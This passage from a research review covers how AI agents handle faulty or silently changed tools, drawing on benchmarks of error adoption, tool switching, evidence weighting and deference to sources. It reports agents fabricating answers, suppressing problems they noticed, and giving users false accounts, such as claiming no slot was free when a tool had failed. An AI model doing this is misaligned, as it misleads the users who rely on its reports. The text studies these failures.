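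Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with a loud fault, 58.8% of trials with a silent fault, and 26.8% of trials where the call had worked correctly. If agents would have treated 26.8% of the results in the silent-fault trials as problems even without a fault, they detected only about 44% of the silent faults, since (0.588 − 0.268)/(1 − 0.268) = 0.44.

At these rates, an agent's complaint is only weak evidence of a silent fault, with a likelihood ratio of 0.588/0.268, or about 2.2. If one call in 20 has such a fault, a complaint raises the probability of one from 5% to about 10%. A harness that discarded every output an agent complained about would therefore mostly discard correct ones.

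Kraishan used another model to judge whether each agent had noticed a problem, based on what the agent wrote next. The judge agreed with a human on 85.9% of a sample. An agent that noticed an error but didn't mention it counted as not noticing. The measure may therefore underestimate detection, since the Qwen results above suggest that agents' answers often leave out problems that appear in their reasoning. But an unreported suspicion doesn't help someone who only reads the agent's messages.

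Studies have found conflicting results on whether reasoning before answering helps. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with more direct versions of the same models. The reasoning models reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often, although they changed their next action more often. When Kaynar and colleagues removed step-by-step reasoning from their agents, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Yang and colleagues found that both Qwen models they tested in reasoning mode adopted fewer plausible errors with all three tools. One possible explanation is that reasoning reduces errors in the answer without making an agent more likely to mention them. Kraishan's comparison is also small, and one of the reasoning models sometimes failed to issue its tool calls properly.

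### Faults that an agent could work around

An agent that notices a fault also needs to find a way around it. ToolBench-X, the benchmark by Tian and colleagues, contains 1,106 tasks that can be solved despite faulty tools, for example by retrying a call, converting a unit or consulting another tool. The table shows the average accuracy of the 12 tested models for each type of fault.

| Fault | What happens | Average accuracy |
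|---|---|---|
| Output drift | The right value arrives in an unexpected format | 58% |
| Specification drift | The tool no longer matches its description, for example in its units | 42% |
| Execution failure | The tool times out or crashes | 33% |
| Cross-source conflict | Several tools return incomplete or contradictory evidence | 32% |
| Invocation error | The tool receives an altered or incomplete request | 26% |

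The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of all tasks, and GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%. On a sample of 200 tasks, five models scored roughly 35 to 50 percentage points higher when the tools worked, so tool faults caused most of the failures.

Tian and colleagues had these five models retry the tasks they had failed. Allowing ten more rounds of tool calls raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 points, while giving a short description of the fault raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. The models could often work around a problem once they knew what it was, but they rarely identified it themselves. A deployed agent would not get this help, because someone would have to know both that the first answer was wrong and why.

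These scores don't measure how often agents accept wrong outputs, because many of the faults were obvious and some failures came from agents giving up too early. The high accuracy on output drift doesn't show that agents resist wrong values either, since the correct value was still in the output. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models with disturbances at four stages of tool use, from the tool's interface to its output. Disturbed outputs were the largest source of failure.

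### When is it reasonable to accept the output?

A high adoption rate does not by itself show bad judgement. Agents use tools because the tools usually know more. Suppose an agent is right with probability a, a tool is right with probability r, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, the odds that the tool is right and the agent wrong, against the reverse, are

r(1 − a) / [a(1 − r)]

These odds are above 1 whenever r is greater than a, so an agent that can use only one of the two answers should choose the tool's. In the arithmetic test by Yang and colleagues, the models were right 85.3% of the time on their own. If a code executor is normally right 99% of the time, it is about 17 times as likely to be right as the model when they disagree. An agent that knows only these averages should accept the tool's number, even though the tool was always wrong in this experiment.

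The override rate counts only questions the model answers correctly without the tool, but the agent does not know which questions those are. In one of the longer tests, a sub-agent read a story and reported on it, and the agent then answered a four-option question. The override rate was 91.9%. Without the report, however, the models answered only 40.3% of the questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%, so many of the correct answers that a wrong report displaced must have been partly guesses. Accepting the report was a sensible choice, because the models were right 99.2% of the time when the report was correct.

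In other cases, accepting the tool's output is harder to justify. An agent needs no outside information to see that the sum of two positive numbers can't be negative, or that "11" is not the name of a chancellor. The models also did well on the same arithmetic when the wrong number came from a user. An agent that finds a conflict can still use the tool's answer and tell the user about the conflict, but the agents rarely did so.

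### The reliability a tool needs

Kawada and Kellis derive how reliable a source must be before it improves a given model's answers. Let G be the model's accuracy on its own, P₊ its accuracy when the source provides a correct answer, and P₋ its accuracy when the source provides a wrong one. If the source is right with probability r, the model's accuracy with the source is

rP₊ + (1 − r)P₋

This is greater than G when r is above the threshold

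(G − P₋) / (P₊ − P₋)

provided that correct answers help the model more than wrong ones do. If P₊ and P₋ stay the same, the threshold rises with G, because a more competent model has more correct answers to lose.

In the arithmetic tests, a wrong answer close to the right one reduced accuracy from 76.3% to 22.4% on questions the models could usually solve. Suppose a correct answer from the tool would raise accuracy to 95%. The threshold above which the tool improves accuracy is then (0.763 − 0.224)/(0.95 − 0.224), or 74% reliability. A tool that is 95% reliable would raise accuracy from 76% to 91%. If its reliability fell to 60% and the model kept treating it the same way, accuracy would drop to 66%, which is worse than without the tool.

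On questions that the models could almost never solve alone, a nearly correct wrong answer raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, perhaps because it gave the models a useful starting point. In eight of the nine models, the threshold was below zero on the hardest questions, so even a source that always made this kind of error would have helped. The threshold rose steeply on easier questions. A source with a fixed reliability could therefore help a model on one question and harm it on another, so no single rule about when to consult that source was best for every question.

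The formula assumes that a source's true reliability doesn't affect how a model treats it. This is reasonable just after a silent change, when the agent has no evidence that anything is different. If the agent learned to discount the tool, P₊ and P₋ would change, and so would the threshold. The measurements come from arithmetic, where the researchers could estimate a model's competence by asking each question 48 times. An agent at work would need a way to estimate its chance of being right with less computation.

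### Ignoring correct outputs

Agents can also trust their tools too little. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Some tasks required a tool, which returned a value the model would not have guessed. Others came with the same tools but needed none. The benchmark separates four failures: skipping a necessary call, ignoring the result, inventing unsupported information, and calling a tool unnecessarily. The best model used its tools properly 86.33% of the time. This score combines all four failures, so it does not show how often models ignored a correct result.

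*ToolFailBench* includes trap tasks, for which it records both the value the tool returns and the value the model probably remembers. An agent passes by using the tool's value. The overreliance study presents almost the same situation, a search result that contradicts the model's memory, but there the agent should reject the search result. An agent that always followed its tools would get a perfect score on the trap tasks and the worst possible score in the overreliance study, while one that always followed its memory would do the opposite.

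To tell whether an agent distinguishes good outputs from bad ones, we therefore need its scores on both kinds of output from the same tool. Yang and colleagues tested six models this way. With the code executor, the models gave the right answer 99.8% of the time when the output was correct, and adopted 40.2% of the wrong outputs. With web search, the corresponding figures were 94.2% and 75.4%. The models partly distinguished correct calculations from wrong ones, but they followed most search results, whether correct or wrong. Prompts and labels that asked for more caution reduced adoption by a few points on average, and some also reduced accuracy when the outputs were correct.

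### A wrong tool and a changed tool

Most of these tests reveal little about how agents treat a tool whose reliability has changed. In the main experiments by Yang and colleagues, a corrupted tool was wrong from the first call, so the agent had no earlier correct outputs from it to compare. It also had no feedback about past answers. Specification drift in ToolBench-X resembles a change, since the tool's description is out of date, but the agent never sees the tool working as described. Kraishan's silent faults are closer to a change in reliability because they appear partway through a task. However, each occurs only once and the tool then works normally again, so an agent would be right to keep trusting it.

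The adoption rate therefore measures how much an agent trusts a tool by default. Suppose an agent adopts 68% of a stock lookup's errors, the average rate for plausible errors in web search. While the lookup is 95% reliable, about 3% of the agent's answers will contain one of its errors. If reliability silently falls to 60%, that share rises to 27%. This assumes that the agent keeps adopting errors at the same rate even as they cause more cancelled orders. An agent that learned from the cancellations would adopt fewer, but the agents in these experiments had no track record to learn from.

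## Do agents adapt when a tool changes during a session?

An agent can discover that a tool has changed only if it has seen how the tool behaved before. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave agents this experience by switching which tools worked partway through a long session. The test is modelled on a card-sorting task in which psychologists change the sorting rule without warning.

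### Three groups of interchangeable tools

The agent acts as a scheduling assistant for 90 turns. On each turn, a user asks for a meeting, and the agent must look up the participants' preferences, find a suitable time and draft a message. It has three groups of five tools for finding a time. The tools all take the same inputs and return the same kind of result, differing only in their names and descriptions. Only one group works at any moment, and calls to the other two return a failure message with no details.

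Group A works for the first 15 turns, and then group B works instead. The tools' descriptions stay the same, and nothing in the agent's context mentions the change. After turn 40, Ye copies the session and continues it in three ways. In one copy A works again, in another C works for the first time, and in the third B keeps working, as a control to show how the agent would have behaved without a change. After turn 65, Ye splits each of the two changed copies in three in the same way. Ye ran each model through this procedure 16 times in Hermes Agent, an open-source harness.

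The main measure is the share of the agent's time-finding calls that go to the working group. Multiplying the shares from all the periods since turn 15 gives an overall score between 0 and 1. Ye also records task completion, counting a turn as complete if the agent calls at least one working tool, uses the required supporting tools and takes no forbidden action, such as sending the message. Extra calls to failing groups don't affect completion. A third measure, the single-routine rate, is the share of periods in which the agent calls the same combination of groups on every turn.

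### Dropping the working group or calling everything

The table shows the 25 turns after turn 40. Each cell gives the share of calls to the working group, then the share of completed turns.

| Model | B keeps working (control) | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52%, 98% | 52%, 100% | 25%, 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86%, 94% | 53%, 75% | 40%, 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 40%, 100% | 82%, 99% | 17%, 60% |
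| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 70%, 80% | 74%, 74% | 23%, 39% |

All four models did worst when a group that had never worked before became the right one. This is surprising because the agent could see every failure and had only three groups to try. An agent that kept trying groups until one succeeded would have completed nearly every turn.

GPT-5.5 usually kept using the working group but also called the others. It followed a single routine in only 9% of periods, compared with at least half for the other three models. Claude Opus 4.8, which Ye tested in six sessions, behaved similarly when C took over. It completed 99% of the turns, although it sent only 34% of its calls to C. When A came back, the model sent 97% of its calls to A.

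DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to commit to one group. Sessions went well when that group worked, but the agent often kept calling it when it didn't. In one session, the agent settled on A at the start and ignored both later changes. At turn 41, both of its calls failed. It wrote "All failed" in its reasoning, then drafted the message using a time from a supporting tool that compares time zones. It did much the same for the next 24 turns.

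MiMo-V2.5 often used a mixture of A and B. Its high share of calls to A after A's return may reflect a habit of trying A first and turning to B when A fails, rather than quick adaptation. That habit would also explain why only 40% of its calls went to B in the control, where B was still working. In one session where C took over, MiMo made eight calls to A and B and none to C. It treated the failures as information about the calendar and told the user that no morning slot was available. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite made no calls to the working group on 57% of turns when C took over.

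The history before a change had little effect on the share of calls. For example, two routes back to B, one through A and one through C, led to shares within six percentage points of each other in every model. Task completion varied more. When C first started working at turn 66 instead of turn 41, completion was 69% for GPT-5.5, 44% for DeepSeek and 23% for Gemini, all well below their figures in the table. MiMo's was 68%, slightly above its figure in the table.

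Ye checked whether the failure messages were too terse by testing a new one that identified the failed tool as temporarily unavailable. In these sessions, the working group went from A to B to C and back to A. GPT-5.5's overall score was 0.06 with the old message and 0.05 with the new one, and DeepSeek's average score changed by 0.02. These comparisons included only five sessions with the new message for GPT-5.5 and four for DeepSeek. The models' patterns also persisted in a second harness, where DeepSeek missed the working group on about three-quarters of the turns after each of the first two changes and recovered only when its original choice worked again.

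### Rivals or parts of one service

Ye changed how the descriptions related the groups to each other in two further settings, one with four groups of tools for investigating software incidents and the other with five for cloud storage. In one version, the descriptions presented the groups as separate feeds, all of which the agent needed for complete information. In the other, they presented the groups as rival providers, any of which could do the job.

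In 53 of 64 matched comparisons, agents called fewer tool groups per turn when the descriptions presented the groups as competing options. With the storage tools, GPT-5.5 went from calling all five groups to an average of 1.15, and its score rose from 0.00 to 0.28. DeepSeek's score with the incident tools rose from 0.02 to 0.26. Gemini also called fewer storage groups, down from 3.5 to 1.2, but it settled on a group that didn't work, and its score stayed near zero.

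An agent that calls every feed is following the descriptions, so the low scores in the first version are not good evidence of rigidity. The comparison does show that a developer's wording can determine whether an agent treats a second tool as a replacement for the first.

### An instruction to switch after a failure

Ye then returned to the scheduling tools and added three sentences to the agent's standing instructions. In the first, Ye told the agent to track which tool had succeeded most recently and keep using it. In the second, Ye told it to base every turn on the latest feedback, reusing a tool that had just worked and switching to a different group as soon as it failed. In the third, Ye told it not to mix groups in one turn or stay with a tool that had stopped working.

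| Model | Score without the instruction | Score with it | Turns that missed group C when it first worked, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18%, 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36%, 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34%, 44% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61%, 52% |

The instruction worked well for the two more capable models. In one DeepSeek session, as soon as B failed, the agent tried A and then C, and it used only C from the next turn on. The other two models barely responded to the instruction, and Ye suggests that they may need stronger prompts, training or external control. With only four models, the link between capability and the instruction's effect is tentative.

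GPT-5.5's rise from 0.14 to 0.86 overstates how much more work it completed. An agent that always calls the working group and one other group sends half its calls to the working group in every period. After three periods it scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125, even though it has completed every turn. GPT-5.5 already completed about 92% of its turns without the instruction, so much of the rise came from dropping unnecessary calls. The practical gain was probably larger for DeepSeek, which had often missed the working group.

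A more important limit is that the test makes changes unusually easy to recognise. Agents aren't told when a tool changes, but they can see each failed call. Each tool also either always works or always fails, so a single failure proves that something has changed, and switching at once is the right response.

With an ordinary tool, the same rule makes the agent switch too readily. Suppose the agent can see every error and chooses between the stock lookup, which is right 95% of the time, and a second catalogue that is right 80% of the time. It uses the lookup for an average of 20 calls before an error sends it to the catalogue for five calls. About 23 of those 25 answers are right, or 92%, which is worse than the 95% it would get by staying with the lookup. If the lookup's reliability falls to 60%, the rule gives 73% accuracy, which is better than staying with the lookup but worse than the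 80% from moving to the catalogue permanently. A filter that requires several errors before switching would avoid most of the needless switches.

### When the values turn wrong and no call fails

No published test seems to directly examine the harder case, in which a tool works for a while and then starts to make frequent silent errors without recovering. In Kraishan's trials, each silent fault affects only one call. Kraishan also describes *ToolMaze*, a benchmark that includes silent faults and permanent ones in tasks that the agent can complete by another route. Agents had the most trouble recovering from the silent faults. But recovery in a task doesn't measure how an agent's trust in a tool changes as evidence builds up.

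The results of Ye's test may not apply to silent errors. GPT-5.5's habit of calling every group works because the agent can see which groups failed and use the one result it gets. If all three groups returned a plausible time, the agent would have to decide which one to believe.

### Tools that exchange names

The benchmark *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to silent change in one respect, because a call to a changed tool can succeed and return the output of a different function. The agent gets 28 tools with meaningless names such as "fn_fc40" and must learn what each one does by trying it. It then works through five tasks in a row. In one condition, seven of the names switch to different functions between tasks, without notice to the agent.

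With ordinary names, the 15 models completed all five tasks in 93% of episodes on average. Scrambling the names reduced this to 32%, and moving some of them between tasks reduced it to 23%. Even when names moved, Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90%, but most weaker models had already failed before any names moved.

Some agents kept calling a tool name after its function had changed. Qwen 3.6 27B did this 3.7 times per task, Claude Sonnet 5 2.3 times, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.9 times. A few such calls are unavoidable, since an agent that gets no warning can only discover a change by making one. But in one episode, Qwen was using "fn_fc40" to search for files, and its calls returned empty lists after that name's function changed. Like MiMo with the calendar, Qwen did not suspect the tool. It assumed that it had the wrong file name and kept trying new patterns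 with the same tool.

The strong models recovered, but they needed many extra actions. Toh and colleagues describe a way to find a function that has moved in only a few calls. If the name that used to search files now lists network ports, the name that used to list ports must now do something else, so the agent calls that one next. Because the seven names move in a ring, repeating this step finds the file search within six extra calls. The average is 4.25 extra calls per task, including tasks whose tools have not moved. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead used about 19 more actions per task than it did without the moves, and Claude Sonnet 5 used about 21 more. Both mostly searched through the tools again. Gemini called the next name in the chain about as often as random choice would predict, and Sonnet did so slightly more often.

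This standard is demanding because neither model had tried all 28 functions successfully before the first move, which left gaps in their maps, and nobody had told them that the names moved in a ring. Real software updates rarely follow such a neat pattern. More reasoning raised Gemini's completion rate from 10% to 90% and Sonnet's from 60% to 100%, but it did so by making the search less wasteful.

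Another condition combined the moving names with random timeouts on 15% of calls and time limits on some tasks. The agent then had to retry after a timeout but look elsewhere after a move. On average the models completed only 3% of episodes. GPT-5.4 eventually repeated 44% of the calls that had timed out, down from 59% when timeouts were the only problem. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 79% to 89%. It also made more than twice as many calls to outdated names and completed no episodes.

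### Rigidity and recency in simpler tasks

Experiments borrowed from psychology show how language models respond to success and failure without the complications of tool use. In one such experiment, a card-sorting task, a player matches cards by colour, shape or number, learns only whether each match was correct, and has to notice when the rule changes. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 120 people over 64 rounds. Four of the models made more correct matches than people did, and the fifth, DeepSeek-R1, made about as many.

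Four models made most of their errors by applying the old rule after it had changed, whereas people made more errors of other kinds. Even a perfect player makes one such error after every change, because that error reveals the change. A player who makes few other mistakes will therefore have mostly errors of this type, so a high share of them does not by itself show rigidity. The players also knew that the rule could change, unlike Ye's agents, which may partly explain why the models did so well here.

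Two other experiments seem to contradict each other. In the first, from *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025), GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose between two options 100 times. In one game, a safe option always paid nothing, while a risky one usually paid 1 point but lost 10 points on a tenth of the rounds. After a large loss, the models mostly avoided the risky option on the next round, but one round later the loss had almost no effect on their choices. Across all the games, the models chose whichever option had just paid more between 78% and 91% of the time, depending on the model and on how it received the history. People did so 67% of the time. An agent that treated tools this way would distrust a tool for one call after an error and then trust it again.

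*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) found that models often stuck with one option even when it was no better than the other. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 searched for gold on two planets, each of which yielded gold on 25% of visits. With the least random settings, the models made at least 80% of their visits to one planet in 90% to 97% of runs. After finding nothing, they switched planets only 3% to 9% of the time.

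A difference in feedback may explain the contrast. Horowitz and Plonsky showed the models the reward from both options on each round, while Wang and colleagues showed only the result of the chosen planet. Without seeing the alternative's results, the models had little reason to try it. An agent that always calls the same tool usually sees only that tool's results too. However, the experiments also used different models, and the odds in the planet task never changed, so the models lost little by sticking with their choice.

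*Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models and people on a game with four options whose payoffs changed over 300 rounds. Models that answered directly fell behind people much faster than in a simpler game with fixed payoffs. Models that reasoned first did better, and some matched people's results, but they were still less effective than people at checking options they had become unsure about.

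All of these except Ye's test and *ScrambleToolBench* used models from 2024 and 2025. A newer experiment suggests that strong models can do the necessary reasoning if they know how a partner's reliability may change. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) presents 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions about relying on an imperfect partner. In one, the model schedules jobs and knows that a software update after the first stage will affect the partner's work in one area only. The scenarios include all the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best decision at every stage. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 97% of the scenarios, while six other models did so in 56% to 82%.

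In 36 pairs of histories, three of the six models changed their choice whenever the evidence warranted it, and only then. They still sometimes took the wrong action, for example by choosing more protection than the risk justified, so ignoring evidence was not the main cause of the weaker results. An agent facing a silent change does not have the help these models had, because it has to work out for itself that the tool's reliability can change.

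### How much is a track record worth to a model?

An agent also needs to know how readily to change its estimate of a tool's reliability. Suppose its memory shows that the stock lookup was correct on 61 of 64 checked calls and another tool on 19 of 20. Both estimates are about 95%, but the first should move less when new results arrive because more evidence supports it.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured whether language models respect this difference. They used coin tosses, where the correct answer is easy to calculate. A model reads either a list of 64 outcomes or a summary of the same outcomes, such as 16 heads and 48 tails. It then reads 16 new outcomes and estimates the coin's chance of landing heads. By repeating this with different proportions of heads in the old and new outcomes, the researchers could fit the equation

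estimate = c + a × (old share of heads) + S × (new share of heads)

Here a measures the influence of the old outcomes, S measures the influence of the new ones, and c is a constant. The weight of the old record, in observations, is

w = 16 × a/S

An ideal reasoner who knows that the coin's bias is fixed gives 64 old outcomes four times as much weight as 16 new ones, so a/S is 4 and w is 64. These values are the same for the list and the summary, because the order of the tosses carries no information about a fixed bias.

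All the figures in this table should be 64. When nine models with between 8 and 397 billion parameters answered without reasoning first, they treated the list as worth between 20 and 53 observations, depending on the model, and the summary as worth between 9 and 151. The weight also depended on whether the researchers asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability of heads on the next one.

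| Model | List, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | List, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Larger models came no closer to 64. Li and colleagues propose that the models form the estimate again from the text in front of them each time they answer, rather than keeping a count of their evidence, so the weight depends on what they pick up from the text. A model reading a summary can easily take the proportion and ignore the total. The models with 8 to 12 billion parameters gave a summary of 64 outcomes only 0.7 to 3.5 times the weight of a summary of eight. Some of the larger models gave the stated total too much weight.

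The format of the new evidence also mattered. Three models hardly used the new outcomes to predict the next toss when those outcomes continued on the same line as the old list. Giving the new outcomes as a count moved the estimate about twice as far as listing them one by one.

Three of the models did much better when they could reason before answering. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated the estimate from the total. The same 64 observations then carried the weight of 58 to 67 observations, whether they came as a list or as a summary. The models still miscounted, more often with lists. Their answers matched the true totals in 64% to 79% of cases after a list, compared with 94% to 99% after a summary. When Qwen3.8-27B miscounted in a way that changed the answer, its answer nearly always matched the wrong count. Working through a list also took more than twice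 as much text as working through a summary.

Leading commercial models were more accurate. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon weighted both the list and the summary at about 64 observations, although Claude's reasoning cannot be switched off. GPT-6 Sol gave the list about the right weight but weighted the summary at only 39 to 49 observations.

### What this means for an agent's memory

These differences are large enough to change how an agent treats a tool. Suppose its memory records that the lookup was right on 61 of 64 checked calls, and then only 10 of the next 16 are correct. Pooling all 80 results gives a reliability of 89%. A model that gives this record the weight of nine observations would estimate 74% and start to rely on the lookup less, while one that gives it the weight of 151 would estimate 92% and carry on almost as before.

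A harness often summarizes old parts of a session to save space, which can change how quickly an agent adapts. Some models give a summary more weight than the list it replaces and others give it less, so no single correction would work for every model. A note that contains only a percentage is worse, because it leaves out how much evidence there was. The agent should store the counts and write out the new totals before it makes a decision, or the harness can add them up.

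Pooling also treats the lookup as unchanged, so 89% is too high if it has degraded. A model that undervalues its record will then adapt faster, but only by accident. It will also overreact when nothing has changed. Since totals don't show the order of the errors, a useful memory would keep separate counts for successive periods, along with the most recent results in order.

Experiments with memory show that storing information about tools does not ensure that agents adapt. Toh and colleagues gave four models a lasting record of what each tool did and how confident the model was about it. When tool names changed between tasks, the record raised task completion by an average of 14 percentage points. Calls to outdated names fell from 3.7 to 2.1 per task for Qwen 3.6 27B but rose from 2.4 to 2.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because it failed to remove old entries. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) estimates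 the reliability of each language model that advises an agent and updates the estimate from verified feedback. When the advisers received more misleading information, their accuracy and the estimates both fell, but the estimates still differed from the advisers' actual accuracy.

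## Can agents be told which outputs to discount?

An agent that fails to learn from a tool's errors might still adjust if someone who knows about them tells it. A provider could attach a reliability figure to each output, or a developer could add a warning to the agent's instructions. Either would help only if the agent gave the output roughly the right weight. Researchers have tested whether agents do this when given percentages, verbal labels, warnings and general instructions to be careful.

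### A stated accuracy

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave small models four-choice exam questions with a suggested answer. In one experiment, the prompt attributed the suggestion to "an independent predictor" that is right with a stated probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. By the formula for a tool of known reliability, the suggestion should shift the log-odds of the suggested answer by log(3r/(1 − r)). They sampled each model's answers at least 200 times per question to estimate the probability of each answer with and without the suggestion.

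| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | rules the answer out | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |

Raising the predictor's stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should move the log-odds of its suggested answer by 5.89, but it moved them by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Both models leaned towards the suggested answer even when the prompt stated that the predictor was never right.

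Each shift can also be converted back into the reliability that would justify it. Over the range from 5% to 95%, Qwen treated the predictor as if it were between 81% and 95% reliable, and Gemma as if it were between 60% and 69% reliable. Qwen therefore gave about the right weight to an excellent source but far too much to a poor one. An agent like this would work well with a reliable tool but would hardly react if told that the tool had degraded.

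A blunt enough prompt could make the models less likely to choose an answer. When the prompt said a professor thought the answer was "not" a given option, that option's log-odds fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. Ordinary suggestions raised the log-odds more when they came from a professor (3.9 in Qwen and 3.4 in Gemma) than when they came from the user's dog (2.4 and 2.1). A suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised them by about 0.44 in both models.

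The researchers also placed suggestions in a mock web excerpt and warned the model that the excerpt was untrusted and not to rely on the suggested answer. The warning reduced the shift by between 1.0 and 2.0, depending on the model and source. The remaining shift still multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by between three and eight.

These models have only 2 to 4 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues chose small ones because they needed hundreds of full answers to every question, and they leave open whether much larger models behave the same way.

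### Why a suggestion might keep its pull

Guo and colleagues propose that training could cause this. Suppose a developer rewards a model by R whenever it chooses the suggested answer and penalizes it, with weight β, for departing from its original behaviour. The model's best strategy is then to add R/β to the log-odds of the suggested answer. This amount doesn't depend on the source, so a useless suggestion gets the same boost as a good one.

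That result compares the model before and after training on the same prompt. The experiments compare prompts with and without a suggestion after training, so the researchers split the final shift into three parts:

final shift = A + B − C

A is the original model's response to the suggestion. B is the change that training causes on prompts with a suggestion, and it ideally equals R/β. C is the side effect of training on prompts without one. If a source carries no information, A should be zero, but B can still make the model follow that source.

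Researchers tested the idea on a small network that answered 800 artificial questions. The network first learned to give one source a shift of 1 and to ignore another source that carried no information. They then rewarded it equally for following either source. The network began to follow the uninformative source too, though it still responded more strongly to the informative one.

This shows that such a reward can produce the pattern, but not that it did so in Qwen or Gemma. Guo and colleagues had no access to those models' training records. They also chose which point in the network's training to report because its results resembled the language models' results. Still, such a reward could easily enter ordinary training if people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

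### Larger models respond in different ways

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested four larger models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. In an added sentence, they told the models that a source with 20%, 50% or 90% accuracy had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. The table shows how often models switched to that option on questions they had answered correctly without the sentence. This rate is equivalent to an override rate, except that the wrong answer comes from a sentence in the prompt instead of a tool.

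| Model | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

On their own, the models answered between 43% and 59% of the questions correctly. A model that is right half the time should usually follow a source that disagrees with it if the source is 90% reliable, and usually keep its own answer if the source is 20% reliable. Gemma came closest to this pattern. GPT-5.4 mostly ignored the source at every reliability level, which protected it here but would also keep it from benefiting from a good source. Qwen switched to the source's answer about as often when the source was poor as when it was excellent.

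The ideal rates are unknown, because the table covers only questions the models got right, and the models may have been unusually confident about those. The study also didn't measure how often a model switches to the same wrong option without any claim about a source, so the smallest rates may be partly noise. The models answered directly, with extended reasoning switched off where possible.

Describing the source as an expert could influence the models as much as giving a percentage. When the sentence attributed the wrong answer to "a subject expert", Gemma changed its answer on 66.0% of questions and Claude on 37.0%. When it attributed the answer to "another AI assistant", the rates were 11.1% and 1.3%. A developer who describes a tool as an expert system may therefore lead agents to give it more weight without providing any evidence of its accuracy.

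### Judging a source and using the judgement

Often an agent can see where information came from but isn't told how reliable the source is. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use what they know about sources. A model first answered a numerical question, such as the ratio of pupils to teachers in a country in a given year. The researchers then told it that a named news site had given a different figure and asked what it thought now. The site's figure was either the true value or that value multiplied by a third, a half, two or three. They used 132 sites whose reliability other researchers had already rated, and ran nearly 670,000 trials with 13 models.

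The main measure, source discernment, is the rank correlation between a site's reliability and how much the model revises its answer. It is 1 if a more reliable site always causes a larger revision and 0 if reliability makes no difference. The 13 models scored between 0.02 and 0.06. When two sites made the same claim, a model revised its answer more for the more reliable one only 51% or 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A site's popularity influenced revisions slightly more than its reliability did, with average correlations of 0.07 and 0.03.

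A second measure, truth discernment, is the correlation between the size of a model's revision and how much closer to the truth the claim would bring the model. Scores ranged from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5. Larger and newer models did better on this measure, but not on source discernment.

A model may ignore reliability because it misjudges the source or because it doesn't use its own judgement. To separate these causes, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each site before revising their answers. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published ones, so the models knew something about the sites. The correlation between a model's rating and the size of its revision was only 0.46, even though it had just written the rating. The models therefore misjudged the sites to some extent and also didn't fully use their own judgements. Asking for a rating improved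 source discernment, but only to 0.089.

These results may understate how sensible the models were. A news site's general reputation is weak evidence of whether it would misquote a pupil–teacher ratio, and the researchers acknowledge that a source may be credible on one subject and not on another. Most of the models are also old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newest is GPT-5. However, two models did no better when told in the prompt that they had searched the web and verified that the site made the claim.

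In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), too, ratings changed while actions did not. Models judged the same answer with different labels for its author, and on average they rated it 0.10 points higher on a seven-point scale when the label named the model itself instead of another assistant. They corrected every wrong answer under both labels. Because the correction rate was perfect, the study could not detect any effect of the label on corrections, but the result still means that a developer can't infer how an agent will treat an output from the rating it gives.

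### Labels on search results

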